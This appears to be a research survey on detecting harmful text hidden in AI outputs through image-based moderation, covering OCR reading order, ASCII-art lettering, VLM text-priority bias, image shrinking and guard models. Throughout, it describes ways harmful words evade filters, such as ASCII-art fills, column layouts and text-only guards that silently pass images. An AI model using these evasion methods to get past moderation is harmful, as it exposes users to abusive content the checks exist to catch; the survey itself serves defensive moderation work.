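VLM-based OCR also makes errors that older programs don't. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) compared the two kinds on printed Greek and Arabic books. On Greek, the best system of each kind had a median character error rate of 4.1 per cent. Only the VLM-based systems sometimes repeated text endlessly, inserted stray markup or switched to the wrong script. Because of the repetition, an image check that uses such a system needs to limit the transcript's length. ASCII art may be especially likely to trigger repetition because it has long runs of identical characters, although the study tested only book pages.

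### Columns, cells and reading order

A plain OCR program returns lines from top to bottom, which is wrong for many pages. Here is a small table laid out with spaces:

```
Mon      Tue
water    feed
the      the
fern     cat
```

A person reads two side-by-side columns as separate instructions, "Mon: water the fern" and "Tue: feed the cat". Read line by line across both columns, the text becomes "Mon Tue water feed the the fern cat". All the words are there, but a classifier that looks for a particular instruction may not recognise it in that order.

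A document-layout model identifies the page's structure before an OCR model reads the text. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a layout model, PP-DocLayoutV3, detects the elements on the page and predicts their reading order. The OCR model then reads each cropped region of text, formulas or tables separately, and the system assembles the results into a Markdown document in the predicted order.

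The layout model might classify the example above as two columns of prose, as in a newspaper. The system would then read all of the left column before the right one, and both instructions would be intact. The model might instead classify it as a table with four rows and two columns, and return eight cells with their positions. This is also a correct reading, but Markdown and HTML both write tables row by row, so a text check that reads the result from start to finish gets the scrambled order again. To recover the instructions, the system has to use the cell positions to write the table again column by column, and check both versions.

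A short program can often read a language model's table by row or column without an image, because Markdown and HTML already mark the rows and columns. A layout model is worth using when the markup doesn't show where things appear, as in a PDF, an SVG drawing or a web page whose stylesheet moves blocks around.

Layout models are also unlikely to detect a word spelled out by single letters, such as the first letter of each line, because they identify blocks and cells. In fixed-width text, a program can check for such words by collecting the characters in each column. An 80-column block yields 80 strings. Some will contain short words by chance, so the check would need to ignore very short matches.

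Models learn reading order from their training documents. In *CHURRO* (2025), a project on historical texts, the general model Qwen 2.5 VL failed to produce a coherent transcription of a Classical Chinese page, which is read down each column, starting from the right. The model seems to have read it from left to right and top to bottom, like a modern page. A version fine-tuned for historical documents came close to the correct text. A message deliberately laid out in an unusual order could cause the same failure, and the operator can't fine-tune for every order in advance.

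### Current accuracy

On ordinary documents, the best systems now make few errors. The most widely used benchmark, OmniDocBench v1.6, has 1,651 PDF pages. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives overall scores of 96.87 out of 100 for TeleOCR and 96.83 for Xiaomi's own system, both of which use small models. According to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), the overall score averages the results for text, formulas and tables. The benchmark also measures reading order but leaves it out of the average, so a system can score highly overall and still put columns in the wrong order.

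*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, whose pages are closer to what an image check would process. Language models wrote the 1,475 pages as HTML with stylesheets, and a browser rendered them, so they are model outputs, though harmless ones such as invoices and medical records. Each page comes in a clean version, a digitally degraded version, and a version that has passed through a camera or a social-media upload. The clean versions are the most relevant because an image check renders its own images.

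The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the 58 systems. The published scores for tables and reading order are averages over all three versions and would probably be higher on clean images alone.

| System | Design | Overall, clean images | Tables, all versions | Reading order, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | Layout first, then text | 87.2 | 83.5 | 75.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General VLM | 83.0 | 87.3 | 60.4 |
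| OvisOCR2 | Image straight to text | 81.5 | 82.9 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General VLM | 80.0 | 84.7 | 60.7 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Layout first, then text | 75.9 | 79.3 | 61.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Layout first, then text | 64.5 | 76.6 | 41.0 |

TeleOCR and OvisOCR2 score 10 and 15 points lower here than on OmniDocBench. Part of the drop may be because the new pages are less likely to overlap with the systems' training data, but the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of page. Most systems are weakest on reading order. GLM-5.3-Flash has the best average of all 58 systems across the three versions and leads on tables, but trails TeleOCR by almost 15 points on reading order. A service that expects harmful text in columns should choose a system by its reading-order score.

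These averages understate how much small omissions matter in moderation. On one clean page, Logics-Parsing-v2 left out the label "Social" and its 25 per cent weight while keeping the labels on either side. An omission that small barely lowers a benchmark score, but if the missing words are the harmful ones, the text check passes the page.

### Shapes made of characters

Berezin and colleagues ran two OCR programs, Tesseract and EasyOCR, on rendered samples from ToxASCII. Neither recovered a phrase or even a single large letter. They returned isolated symbols, such as slashes and vertical bars.

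The reason is that Tesseract recognizes text one line at a time. If a letter is seven lines high and drawn at 20 pixels per line, the program treats it as seven lines of text, cuts it into seven strips, and enlarges each one to 36 pixels, so the network never receives the whole letter. For the HI from the first section, the best possible result would be five lines of asterisks, the same string the text check started with. More accurate OCR can't fix this, because a perfect transcript of ASCII art would only reproduce its original characters.

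A layout model may help locate the problem, but it doesn't solve it either. If the model labels a large drawing as a picture, a pipeline like the one in *PolyOCR-Venus* would skip the drawing, because that pipeline reads only text, formulas and tables. But if the output contains no image files, a region labeled as a picture must consist of characters or drawing commands, so an operator could have the system send that region to a vision-language model.

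Shrinking the image first might also help. At a fifth of its size, the seven-line letter is 28 pixels high, about as tall as an ordinary line of text, so Tesseract could treat it as a single character. But the strokes would be blurred and grey, unlike the crisp print that OCR usually reads. The 2021 study of ultra-low-resolution text handled small, blurred scans by enlarging and smoothing them and retraining Tesseract's network to match. The same approach might work on shrunken ASCII art, but there seems to be no published test.

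There also seems to be no published test of a current OCR or layout system on spatially encoded text. The standard benchmarks, described in the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), take their pages from sources such as academic papers, textbooks, newspapers and handwritten notes. Researchers who test rendered ASCII art now tend to use general vision-language models. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (Hua and West, 2026), for example, tested eight. The evidence on dedicated OCR therefore comes from two older programs, although any system that transcribes the small characters faithfully should have the same trouble.

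The closest tests to reading ASCII art use artistic lettering, such as logos and posters. In *Advancing WordArt-Oriented Scene Text Recognition* (2026), the best OCR-specialised vision-language model read 81.5 per cent of the samples correctly, and the best general one 78.4 per cent. A model designed for such lettering and trained on synthetic examples reached 90.4 per cent. ASCII art is probably harder, because its strokes have gaps and its fill characters can themselves be read as text. But training data would be easy to produce, because free software can draw any word in hundreds of ASCII-art fonts and the developer knows which word each drawing shows.

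## Reading the image with vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) can interpret a shape without first turning it into characters, which makes it the most promising way to read ASCII art. However, it often reads the fill characters and misses the large word they form. Shrinking the image usually helps more than rewording the question.

### From patches to an answer

A typical VLM consists of a vision encoder, a connecting layer and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each encoder layer, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's numbers using those of the other patches, so the result for one patch can reflect distant parts of the image. The connecting layer converts the results into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's internal representation of words.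 The language model receives these tokens together with a question, such as "Does this image contain abusive text?", and writes an answer.

This design could succeed where line-by-line OCR fails because the encoder receives the whole picture. Attention can connect a dark patch with those above and below it, which together form the stem of an H.

Image size affects how hard that connection is to make. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder, has patches 14 pixels square. A fill character of 10 by 20 pixels covers about the same area as one patch, so a large letter of 70 by 140 pixels covers about 50 patches, each holding roughly one character. At a fifth of that scale, the letter fits into two patches, each containing about 25 blurred characters. Many systems resize the image first, so the exact numbers vary, but a smaller image leaves fewer patches to connect.

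Training matters too. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI-generated pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a damaged building, with slurs and hate symbols hidden in them. They found that CLIP's internal representations of these pictures clustered by scene, regardless of the hidden message. They suggest this is because CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and captions mostly describe whatever is most obvious. These pictures contain no fill characters, but ASCII art similarly combines an obvious layer of small characters with a less obvious large shape.

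### When the fill spells words

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, tested what happens when the two layers conflict. They drew 100 negative words, from obscenities to "murky", in seven kinds of fill and asked five VLMs whether the emotional tone of each picture was positive, neutral or negative. None of the fills was negative, so a model that answered "negative" had probably read the large word. The table shows how often three of the models answered "negative".

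| Fill | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 100% | 84% | 40% |
| Symbols | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Capital letters | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive English words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive emoji | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Lines of positive poetry | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five models scored zero on pictures filled with positive words or poetry. GPT-4o classified 80 per cent of the word-filled pictures as positive, and in a published example its explanation cited the love and happiness in the small words. Wang and colleagues call this tendency text-priority bias.

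The fill might also have made some shapes harder to recognise, so the researchers compared the pictures with the same words in plain lettering. A standard measure of structural similarity was nearly the same whether the fill was symbols, digits, letters or poetry. GPT-4o's similarity ratings, on a scale of one to ten, fell from 6.96 for symbols to 1.97 for poetry. Since the shapes had barely changed, the more likely cause of the drop is that the fill was readable.

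Emoji are the exception, since they have a positive meaning but hardly distracted GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat emoji as part of the picture and not as text, citing response times that were 35 per cent longer. Longer response times are weak evidence for any particular mechanism, but the emoji result suggests that readable text distracts a model more than positive meaning does.

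Changing the instructions helped only with the easier fills. Telling GPT-4o not to use text recognition made no difference. Giving it three worked examples raised its accuracy from 60 to 84 per cent on digits and from 4 to 40 per cent on letters, but accuracy on words and poetry stayed at zero. Shrinking the picture helped much more. In a test with 20 of the words, accuracy on poetry fill rose from zero at 1,200 by 600 pixels to 90 per cent at 400 by 200, a size at which people struggle to make out individual characters.

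### Eight fills at ten sizes

Hua and West (2026) extended this test to more sizes and newer models in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes*. They used 20 harmful English words and 20 harmful Chinese words, the same seven kinds of fill plus positive Chinese words, and ten scales from 10% to 100% of full size. The eight models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-VL-30B and Nemotron Nano 12B. As in the earlier study, the models judged emotional tone, and a "negative" answer counted as a detection.

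Across all models and scales and both languages, the detection rate was 0.453 for solid blocks, 0.412 for emoji, 0.206 for Chinese words, 0.190 for poetry and 0.062 for English words. Rates for symbols, digits and letters ranged from 0.136 to 0.274.

These averages include large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash detected 79 per cent of the words drawn in solid blocks, and Kimi K2.5 detected 73 per cent, while Mistral Small detected almost nothing in most other fills. But even the two best models detected none of the English words at full size when the fill was letters, English words or poetry.

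Hua and West then tested whether detection rose or fell steadily with scale for each of the 64 combinations of model and fill. Two combinations had no detections at any scale, so they could not be tested. In 37 of the other 62, detection fell significantly as resolution rose, after correction for multiple tests. No combination showed a significant rise.

The decline depended on the fill. At least six of the eight models got significantly worse as the image grew when the fill was digits, letters, English words, poetry or Chinese words, but only one did when it was solid blocks. This pattern fits the explanation that shrinking helps by making the fill illegible, because blocks contain nothing to read at any size.

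A comparison of Chinese-built and Western-built models on Chinese-word fill suggests the same conclusion. At the smallest scale, the two Chinese-built models, Kimi and Qwen3-VL, detected 69 per cent of the words, while the six Western-built models detected 36 per cent. At the three largest scales, the Chinese-built models detected none and the Western-built models detected 11 to 13 per cent. The Chinese-built models may read Chinese fill better and so be more easily distracted by it, though two models are too few to establish this.

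### The 50 per cent threshold

To summarise each decline in one number, Hua and West fitted a logistic curve, which relates the probability of detection *p* to the scale *r*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *βr*

Here *α* sets the starting level and *β* the slope. When *p* is 0.5, the left side is log(1), which is zero, so the curve crosses 50 per cent at

*r* = −*α* / *β*

If *α* is 2 and *β* is −5, the threshold is 0.4. The model then detects about 73 per cent of the words at a scale of 0.2 and about 12 per cent at 0.8. If detection falls as the scale rises, a negative threshold means that the model detects fewer than half of the words even in tiny images, and a threshold above 1 means that it detects more than half even at full size.

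Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL had positive thresholds for all eight fills. Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small and Nemotron Nano had negative thresholds for most fills, including solid blocks. Grok's thresholds mean little because its detection rate barely changed with scale. For example, its threshold for poetry was −6.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −56 to 43.

Half the harmful words still go undetected at this threshold, so it is not a safe setting for moderation. In the example above, no scale would give 95 per cent detection, since the curve reaches only about 88 per cent as the scale approaches zero. The scales are also relative to Hua and West's full-size images, so an operator would have to measure the curve again with its own renderer and model.

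### Tone is not harm

The detection rates from both studies measure emotional tone, which is only a stand-in for harm. In one of Hua and West's published examples, Gemini 3 Flash correctly transcribed the disguised vulgarity "8ss", described it as plain text and answered "neutral". This counted as a miss, although the model had read the word. A prompt that asked about abusive language might have caught it, so the rates probably understate how often models read the shape. The rates also come from only one prompt, which didn't mention ASCII art, and mostly from small or inexpensive models.

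The study also contains no harmless images. A model that answered "negative" to everything would have scored 100 per cent, and without a false positive rate we can't tell how much of the detection at small scales is real. Some models might answer "negative" just because a page is blurred. Including harmless words drawn in the same fills and sizes would have shown how often this happens.

The sample of words is also small. Each point on a model's curve for one fill is based on 40 answers, so a measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Only 30 of 640 comparisons between English and Chinese words showed a significant difference, but with 20 words per language the tests could detect only large gaps. The decline with resolution is better supported because it recurs across many models and fills, and a prompt that lowers every score would not by itself cause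 it.

Asking directly about harm doesn't solve the underlying problem. Qu and colleagues asked nine VLMs whether images with hidden slurs or symbols contained hateful, offensive or inappropriate content, and in some prompts told them that the image was an optical illusion. No model flagged more than 10.2 per cent of the slurs or 9.0 per cent of the symbols. GPT-4o flagged all the same messages when they appeared openly, so it could identify them as harmful but didn't recognise them when they were hidden in the scene.

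### The same drawing as text, image and both

The advantage of rendering is clearest in *ASCIIEval*, where Jia and colleagues gave models the same ASCII drawings as text strings, as rendered images, and as both together. The benchmark has 3,526 drawings of 359 things, such as animals and buildings. Each question offers four choices, so guessing would score 25 per cent, while people score about 98 per cent.

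| Model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% | 36.7% |
| CogVLM2 (open) | 24.7% | 67.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 25.1% | 34.8% | 37.0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained more than 30 points from the image. Adding the string to the image lowered most models' scores, by as much as 12 points, although a few weaker open models gained a little. This suggests that the operator should send the image to the VLM without the string and run the text check separately. When Jia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if either form alone produced it, the score was higher than for any single form.

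Models did better with the string when a drawing was short and its features were packed into a few neighbouring characters, and better with the image when the drawing was larger. However, accuracy levelled off or fell above about 800 characters, less than half of an 80-by-25 block.

*ASCIIEval* covers drawings of objects, with any words removed. Lettering is much harder for VLMs to read, even as an image. Chong rendered the random strings described in the first section and gave the pictures to five of the models. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 39 to 55 per cent similarity with the right answer, and GPT-5.2 from about 13 to 28 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed. Almost no answer was completely correct. Even allowing for the difficulty of random strings, rendering alone doesn't seem to make large lettering easy to read.

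Jia and colleagues offer one reason progress has been uneven. Among open models, those that scored higher on OCR benchmarks tended to score lower on ASCII drawings. Qwen-VL scored 52.3 per cent from images, while its successor of about the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 34.8. Developers may have trained newer models to read small characters so well that the models overlook the shapes those characters form. A correlation across models can't prove this, but reducing the image size limit for Qwen2.5-VL raised its accuracy to 52.3 per cent. The smallest of the four limits tested worked best.

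### Models from 2026

Newer vision-language models can be worse than older ones at reading ASCII art. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 321 pictures of animals, made by converting photographs into grids of characters. The prompt explained that the picture was ASCII art and told the model to ignore the individual characters and look at the overall shape, as if from a distance. GPT-4o recognised 47 per cent of the animals and GPT-5.1 45 per cent. The more recent GPT-5.5 recognised three of the 321 (0.9 per cent), and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5V-Turbo recognised none.

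The test limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which could cut off a model that reasons at length. This probably doesn't explain the whole collapse, because GPT-5.5 recognised 80 per cent of ordinary animal photographs and 73 per cent of stark black-and-white versions under the same limit. The models also had no tools, whereas a model that can run code might shrink the picture itself. The task differs from *ASCIIEval*, which uses drawings by artists and offers four possible answers.

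Seven people recognised 69 per cent of a sample of these animals. That figure is based on only about 35 answers, but it shows that the pictures were hard for people too. For moderation, this means that some of the drawings the models missed would have meant nothing to a user either.

The same benchmark includes 394 scenes with English words hidden in them. The best model read 8 per cent of the words, even though the prompt again told the models to imagine viewing the picture from a distance. People read 83 per cent of a small sample. Newer models are available, so these results don't establish what the best current VLM can do. They do show that an operator can't assume an upgrade will improve the check and should test each new version on ASCII art before switching.

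### Shrinking and blurring

Shrinking an image helps a VLM find hidden content much more than telling the model to step back from it. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested 11 VLMs on 112 scenes that contained hidden words or objects. At full size, no model found more than about 5 per cent of either kind. Even when the question named the right answer, the best result was 11 per cent. On the shrunken images, every model recognised 91 to 100 per cent. Sizes of 32 to 128 pixels worked best for a typical image.

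The paper attributes the improvement to reduced redundancy. At high resolution, many patches produce nearly identical visual tokens, and the model attends to these repeated textures instead of the hidden shape. ASCII art is also full of repeated texture, so the explanation plausibly applies there too, but the experiment used photo-like scenes.

Blurring can have a similar effect. When Qu and colleagues blurred their pictures and then increased the contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3 to 70 per cent. Li and colleagues had tried changing brightness and contrast without blurring, and almost every attempt failed, so removing fine detail seems to matter more than making the picture clearer.

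The limit on how far an image can shrink depends on the model. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) repeated the shrinking test on the same 112 scenes with a smaller VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B. The model's accuracy fell from 17 per cent at the original size to under 3 per cent when the longer side was 64 pixels.

The scenes also differ from a chat page because the hidden word or object is the only thing to find. If a service shrank an 800-pixel-wide page to 64 pixels, a letter of 70 by 140 pixels would become about 6 pixels wide and 11 high, closely surrounded by the rest of the page. Cropping each code block or drawing first and choosing the scale from the height of the letters would be better. That height can't be known in advance, which is a reason to try several scales, as in the earlier two-scale example.

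### Several views of one image

Hua and West recommend research on reading at several scales but don't test it. In the closest experiment, Chen and Soydaner made seven versions of each of Qu and colleagues' pictures: the original, a high-contrast one, a blurred one, one showing only edges, and three that separate foreground from background. A small trained network set the weight of each version, and the system compared the result with pictures of known slurs, symbols and harmless digits.

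The system detected 95.9 per cent of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 9.4 per cent of the harmless ones, which hid digits. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 93.2 per cent. The same system reached 79.5 per cent when given only the original picture, and a variant that weighted all seven versions of the picture equally reached 89.1 per cent. Simple untrained filters reached at most about 60 per cent because they produced many false alarms.

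This is stronger evidence for moderation than a detection rate alone, since it includes harmless pictures built in the same way. But the system can only match messages in its library, so it would suit a service that mainly wants to catch a fixed list of slurs, and would not recognise a new threat or a set of instructions. Its accuracy also dropped on unfamiliar families of symbols, and nobody seems to have tried it on ASCII art.

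Chen and Soydaner also gave the seven versions to Qwen2-VL-2B one at a time, and its accuracy on the 112 scenes rose from 17 to 98 per cent. They counted a picture as solved if the model gave the right answer for any version. A moderator doesn't know the right answer, so the equivalent rule is to flag the output if any version looks harmful, and this multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If each version wrongly triggers the check 2 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, seven versions have a false positive rate of

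1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent. Real errors would overlap, so the rate would probably be lower, but the operator has to measure it on harmless outputs. One way to limit the damage is to use the extra views only on outputs that a text check has flagged as likely ASCII art.

### Training the reader

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can greatly improve a model's recognition of ASCII drawings. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on a separate set of about 11,800 drawings, and its accuracy on *ASCIIEval* images rose from 34.8 to 75.8 per cent. Training only the vision part of the model, by adjusting a small number of added weights, raised accuracy to 75.5 per cent, while training only the language part raised it to 36.0 per cent. The weakness therefore seems to lie mainly in how the model encodes the picture, which partly explains why new prompts improve accuracy so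 little.

A person who checked 100 drawings from the training set answered only 70 per cent correctly, so better data might raise the score further. For lettering, a developer could generate examples with readable fills so that the model learns to ignore them. No one seems to have published results for a VLM trained this way.

Qu and colleagues trained a classifier directly on pictures with hidden hateful messages. They used about 3,000 pictures, half of them harmless illusions of digits and everyday objects, and kept a fifth for testing. Their best version caught 94.7 per cent of the hateful pictures, and 93.1 per cent of the pictures it flagged were hateful. With equal numbers of each kind, this gives a false positive rate of about 7 per cent. In real traffic, where harmful drawings are rare, that rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The collection also contained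 only 62 hateful messages, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect others.

### Combining several models

Hua and West suggest combining VLMs with different weaknesses, but they did not test this either. *GestaltBench* gives some reason to think this could help, because a model's rank on one kind of picture predicts little about its rank on another. GLM-5V-Turbo had the best overall average but recognised none of the ASCII animals, where GPT-4o did best.

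Adding a second model would help little where all the models fail together, as Hua and West's models did on full-size images of words filled with English text, where detection was close to zero. Shrinking the image first improves each model's chance of detecting the word, and a second model may then catch some of what the first one misses. As with multiple views, flagging an output when any model flags it would raise the false positive rate, while requiring two models to flag it would lower that rate but increase misses. No published test has measured that trade-off on ASCII art.

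## What is lost when ordinary text is judged as an image

Most model outputs are plain prose, which means the same thing as text or as an image. A service that already renders some of its outputs could render them all and drop the text check, but only if the image check misses little that the text check would catch. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, models score between zero and more than 60 percentage points lower when they read text as an image, depending on the model. The few direct safety tests show smaller drops, but they mostly use short, openly harmful requests.

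### The same questions in five forms

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven vision-language models questions from seven benchmarks in up to five forms:

- **Text:** the whole question as typed text.
- **Mixed:** typed instructions, with the question as an image.
- **Image:** everything in one image, in black on white.
- **One pass:** the same image, with a typed request to transcribe the text and then answer.
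- **Two passes:** the model first transcribes the image, then answers a new text query that contains only its transcript.

The mixed form is closest to an image check, in which the operator types the moderation question and sends the output as a picture.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-5.2 scored 92.3 per cent from text and 90.9 per cent from the image. InternVL3-8B, a much weaker model, fell from 59.8 to 33.9 per cent. The differences were larger on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

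| Model | Text | Mixed | Image | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 85.1 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 4.5 | 94.9 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 39.6 | 30.7 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 75.9 | 55.1 |

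With everything in the image, only Qwen3-VL-8B lost more than 60 points, and three models scored slightly higher than they did from text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score fell sharply in the mixed form, but the model did well when the instructions were in the image too. It could evidently read the problems, so the arrangement of the request must have changed how it answered. An operator can't assume that a model that scores well in one arrangement will do well in another.

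The loss also depends on what the image looks like. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about scientific papers, it answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly from images of the PDF pages and 52 per cent from the text. On Wikipedia passages it scored 94 per cent from screenshots and 97.5 per cent from text. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do better on real documents because their training data contains many similar pages. If so, a screenshot that uses the chat product's own stylesheet may be easier to judge than an image of plain text on a white background.

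### Why accuracy falls

Sun and colleagues conclude that models reason less when the question is an image. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer when the question was text and 32 when it was an image. With images, it answered without writing out the steps, so it had no chance to catch arithmetic mistakes.

They also classified 5,245 wrong answers from all the models. Calculation errors made up 11.1 per cent of the errors on text and 16.7 per cent of those on images, while the shares for faulty recall and faulty reasoning hardly changed. This fits the explanation, but the models made more errors on images, so a nearly unchanged share still means more errors of recall and reasoning.

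Misreading seems to matter less. Across models and tasks, the correlation between the word error rate of a model's transcripts and its accuracy when answering from them was 0.163. That is very weak, and would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy. However, word error rate counts every word equally, and one misread number can make the answer to an arithmetic problem wrong.

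*VISTA-Bench* instead attributes the gap mainly to weak text recognition. It tests more than 30 models on text and image versions of 1,500 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points, GPT-5.2 lost 11.7, and the worst model lost 31. Part of its evidence is that Qwen3-VL-8B scores higher than InternVL3.5-8B on OCR tests and also has a smaller gap. Two models are weak evidence, and the order is reversed in the GSM8K results above, where InternVL3.5-8B lost nothing and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points.

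Both explanations could be right for different material. Small or unusual lettering is hard to read, while a multi-step problem is hard to solve without writing out the steps. In moderation, the second failure is harder to notice because the model may transcribe the output perfectly and still misjudge it.

### Transcribing first

Asking the model to transcribe the image before answering helps some models a great deal but hurts others. In two passes, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered all it had lost on GSM8K. But GPT-5.2, which had lost nothing, dropped from 96.5 per cent to 77.9 in one pass and 68.2 in two. Over four of the benchmarks, transcribing and answering in one pass matched or beat the plain image in only 16 of 28 combinations of model and benchmark, so it is far from a safe default.

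Better reading can't explain all of the gains. Pixtral-12B solved 75.9 per cent of the problems when told to transcribe an image and then solve the problem, but only 3.8 per cent from typed text, which is already a perfect transcript. The instruction to transcribe probably got the model to write more before answering. An operator might get a similar benefit without transcription by asking the model to explain its assessment before giving a verdict.

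For plain prose, an OCR transcript of the rendered image is at best a copy of the string the service already has. Passing the original string to the text check is simpler and avoids transcription errors. Transcription is worthwhile when the characters a reader sees differ from the code points in the string, as in the encoding tricks that OCR can undo.

Another remedy is a form of training that Sun and colleagues call self-distillation. They collected a model's own worked answers to typed questions, kept the correct ones, and trained the model to produce the same answers from images of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K images rose from 30.7 to 92.7 per cent. The benefit also extended to material outside the training set, as InternVL3-8B, trained only on GSM8K, improved from 33.9 to 68.0 per cent on MMLU images. However, one version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on MMLU gained on images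 but lost six points on typed MMLU questions.

The 92.7 per cent came from training only the language part of the model, while training only the vision part gave 85.3 per cent. For ASCII drawings, nearly all the gain came from the vision part. Reasoning over rendered prose and recognising shapes therefore seem to be separate weaknesses, and training that fixes one may not fix the other.

### Font and size

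In tests by Sun and colleagues, changing only the font shifted accuracy by up to 38 points. Handwriting lowered accuracy the most and was the only style that lowered it on average. The two models they checked misread no more than 1.7 per cent of handwritten characters, which again suggests that the problem is something other than misreading. A monospaced font did little harm on average, which helps image checks because ASCII art needs one.

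In *VISTA-Bench*, ordinary fonts such as Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria gave similar results, but a handwriting font lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMLU from 68.5 to 64.5 per cent. Chat interfaces rarely use handwriting fonts, but an HTML page or a PDF can.

Font size matters more to the design of the check. *VISTA-Bench* tested sizes from 9 to 64 points on an image 800 pixels wide. Accuracy was lowest at 9 points and highest at 32 to 48, then levelled off or fell slightly because lines wrapped more often. The most accurate sizes are too large for code blocks. At 72 dots per inch, a typical monospaced character at 32 points is about 19 pixels wide, so an 800-pixel line holds only about 40 characters, half of what an 80-column block needs.

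Shrinking the image causes the opposite problem. Most of the models Sun and colleagues tested kept their accuracy down to half the original resolution but got much worse below that. This is another reason to keep a full-scale image alongside any shrunken one.

### Colour and emphasis

A model can transcribe every word correctly and still miss how the words look. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 vision-language models on the font, size, style and colour of text in 250 images. Each question had four choices, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

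Thirteen of the models answered 89 to 100 per cent of the colour questions correctly, and the other two were close to chance on everything. Scores for size ranged from 22 to 52 per cent. Style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic) was the hardest, and the best model reached only 34 per cent. The models whose errors the researchers examined answered "regular" for 67 to 80 per cent of the images, whatever the true style.

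Emphasis can carry meaning, as when the bold letters in a harmless paragraph spell a word. A person would notice them at once, but a vision-language model might transcribe the paragraph without the bolding. In Markdown and HTML, a program can usually use the markup to extract bold text for the text check. This is probably more reliable than asking the model.

The results don't establish how models handle faint or tiny text. Every image had a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, so the colour scores apply only to clearly visible text. Each image also used a single font size and style. A model that can't name a font size might still notice a sentence printed much smaller than those around it, because it can compare them.

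Zhou and colleagues then trained an open model on 3,000 synthetic examples. It beat the best closed model on font size but barely improved on font style. They suspect that recognising bold or italic text requires comparing it with the normal form of the same font, which current vision encoders don't do well.

### Guard models that accept images

Guard models are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Many now accept images, and *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) lists eight families that do, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL. Most published scores come from photographs or from different text and image sets, so they don't isolate the effect of rendering text as an image.

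*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tests three guards on the same 100 harmful requests as typed text and as plain text in an image, then repeats the test with two sets of 100 harmless requests, one ordinary and one worded to sound dangerous. The table shows how many of each 100 the guards flagged, first as text and then as an image.

| Guard | Harmful | Harmless, ordinary | Harmless, sounds dangerous |
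|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 99 → 99 | 14 → 11 | 76 → 81 |
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 → 0 | 13 → 0 | 78 → 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (text only) | 81 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 10 → 0 |

GuardReasoner-VL did no worse on the harmful requests when it judged them as images. Its false positive rates hardly changed either, and with 100 items per set, differences of three and five points could easily be due to chance. The rates are high in both formats, so rendering isn't the cause.

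The other two guards scored zero because they do not accept images. The test software removed the image before calling them, so each guard received the same harmless placeholder sentence every time and passed it. A service that added a renderer but kept a text-only guard would fail in the same way, with no error message to warn the operator.

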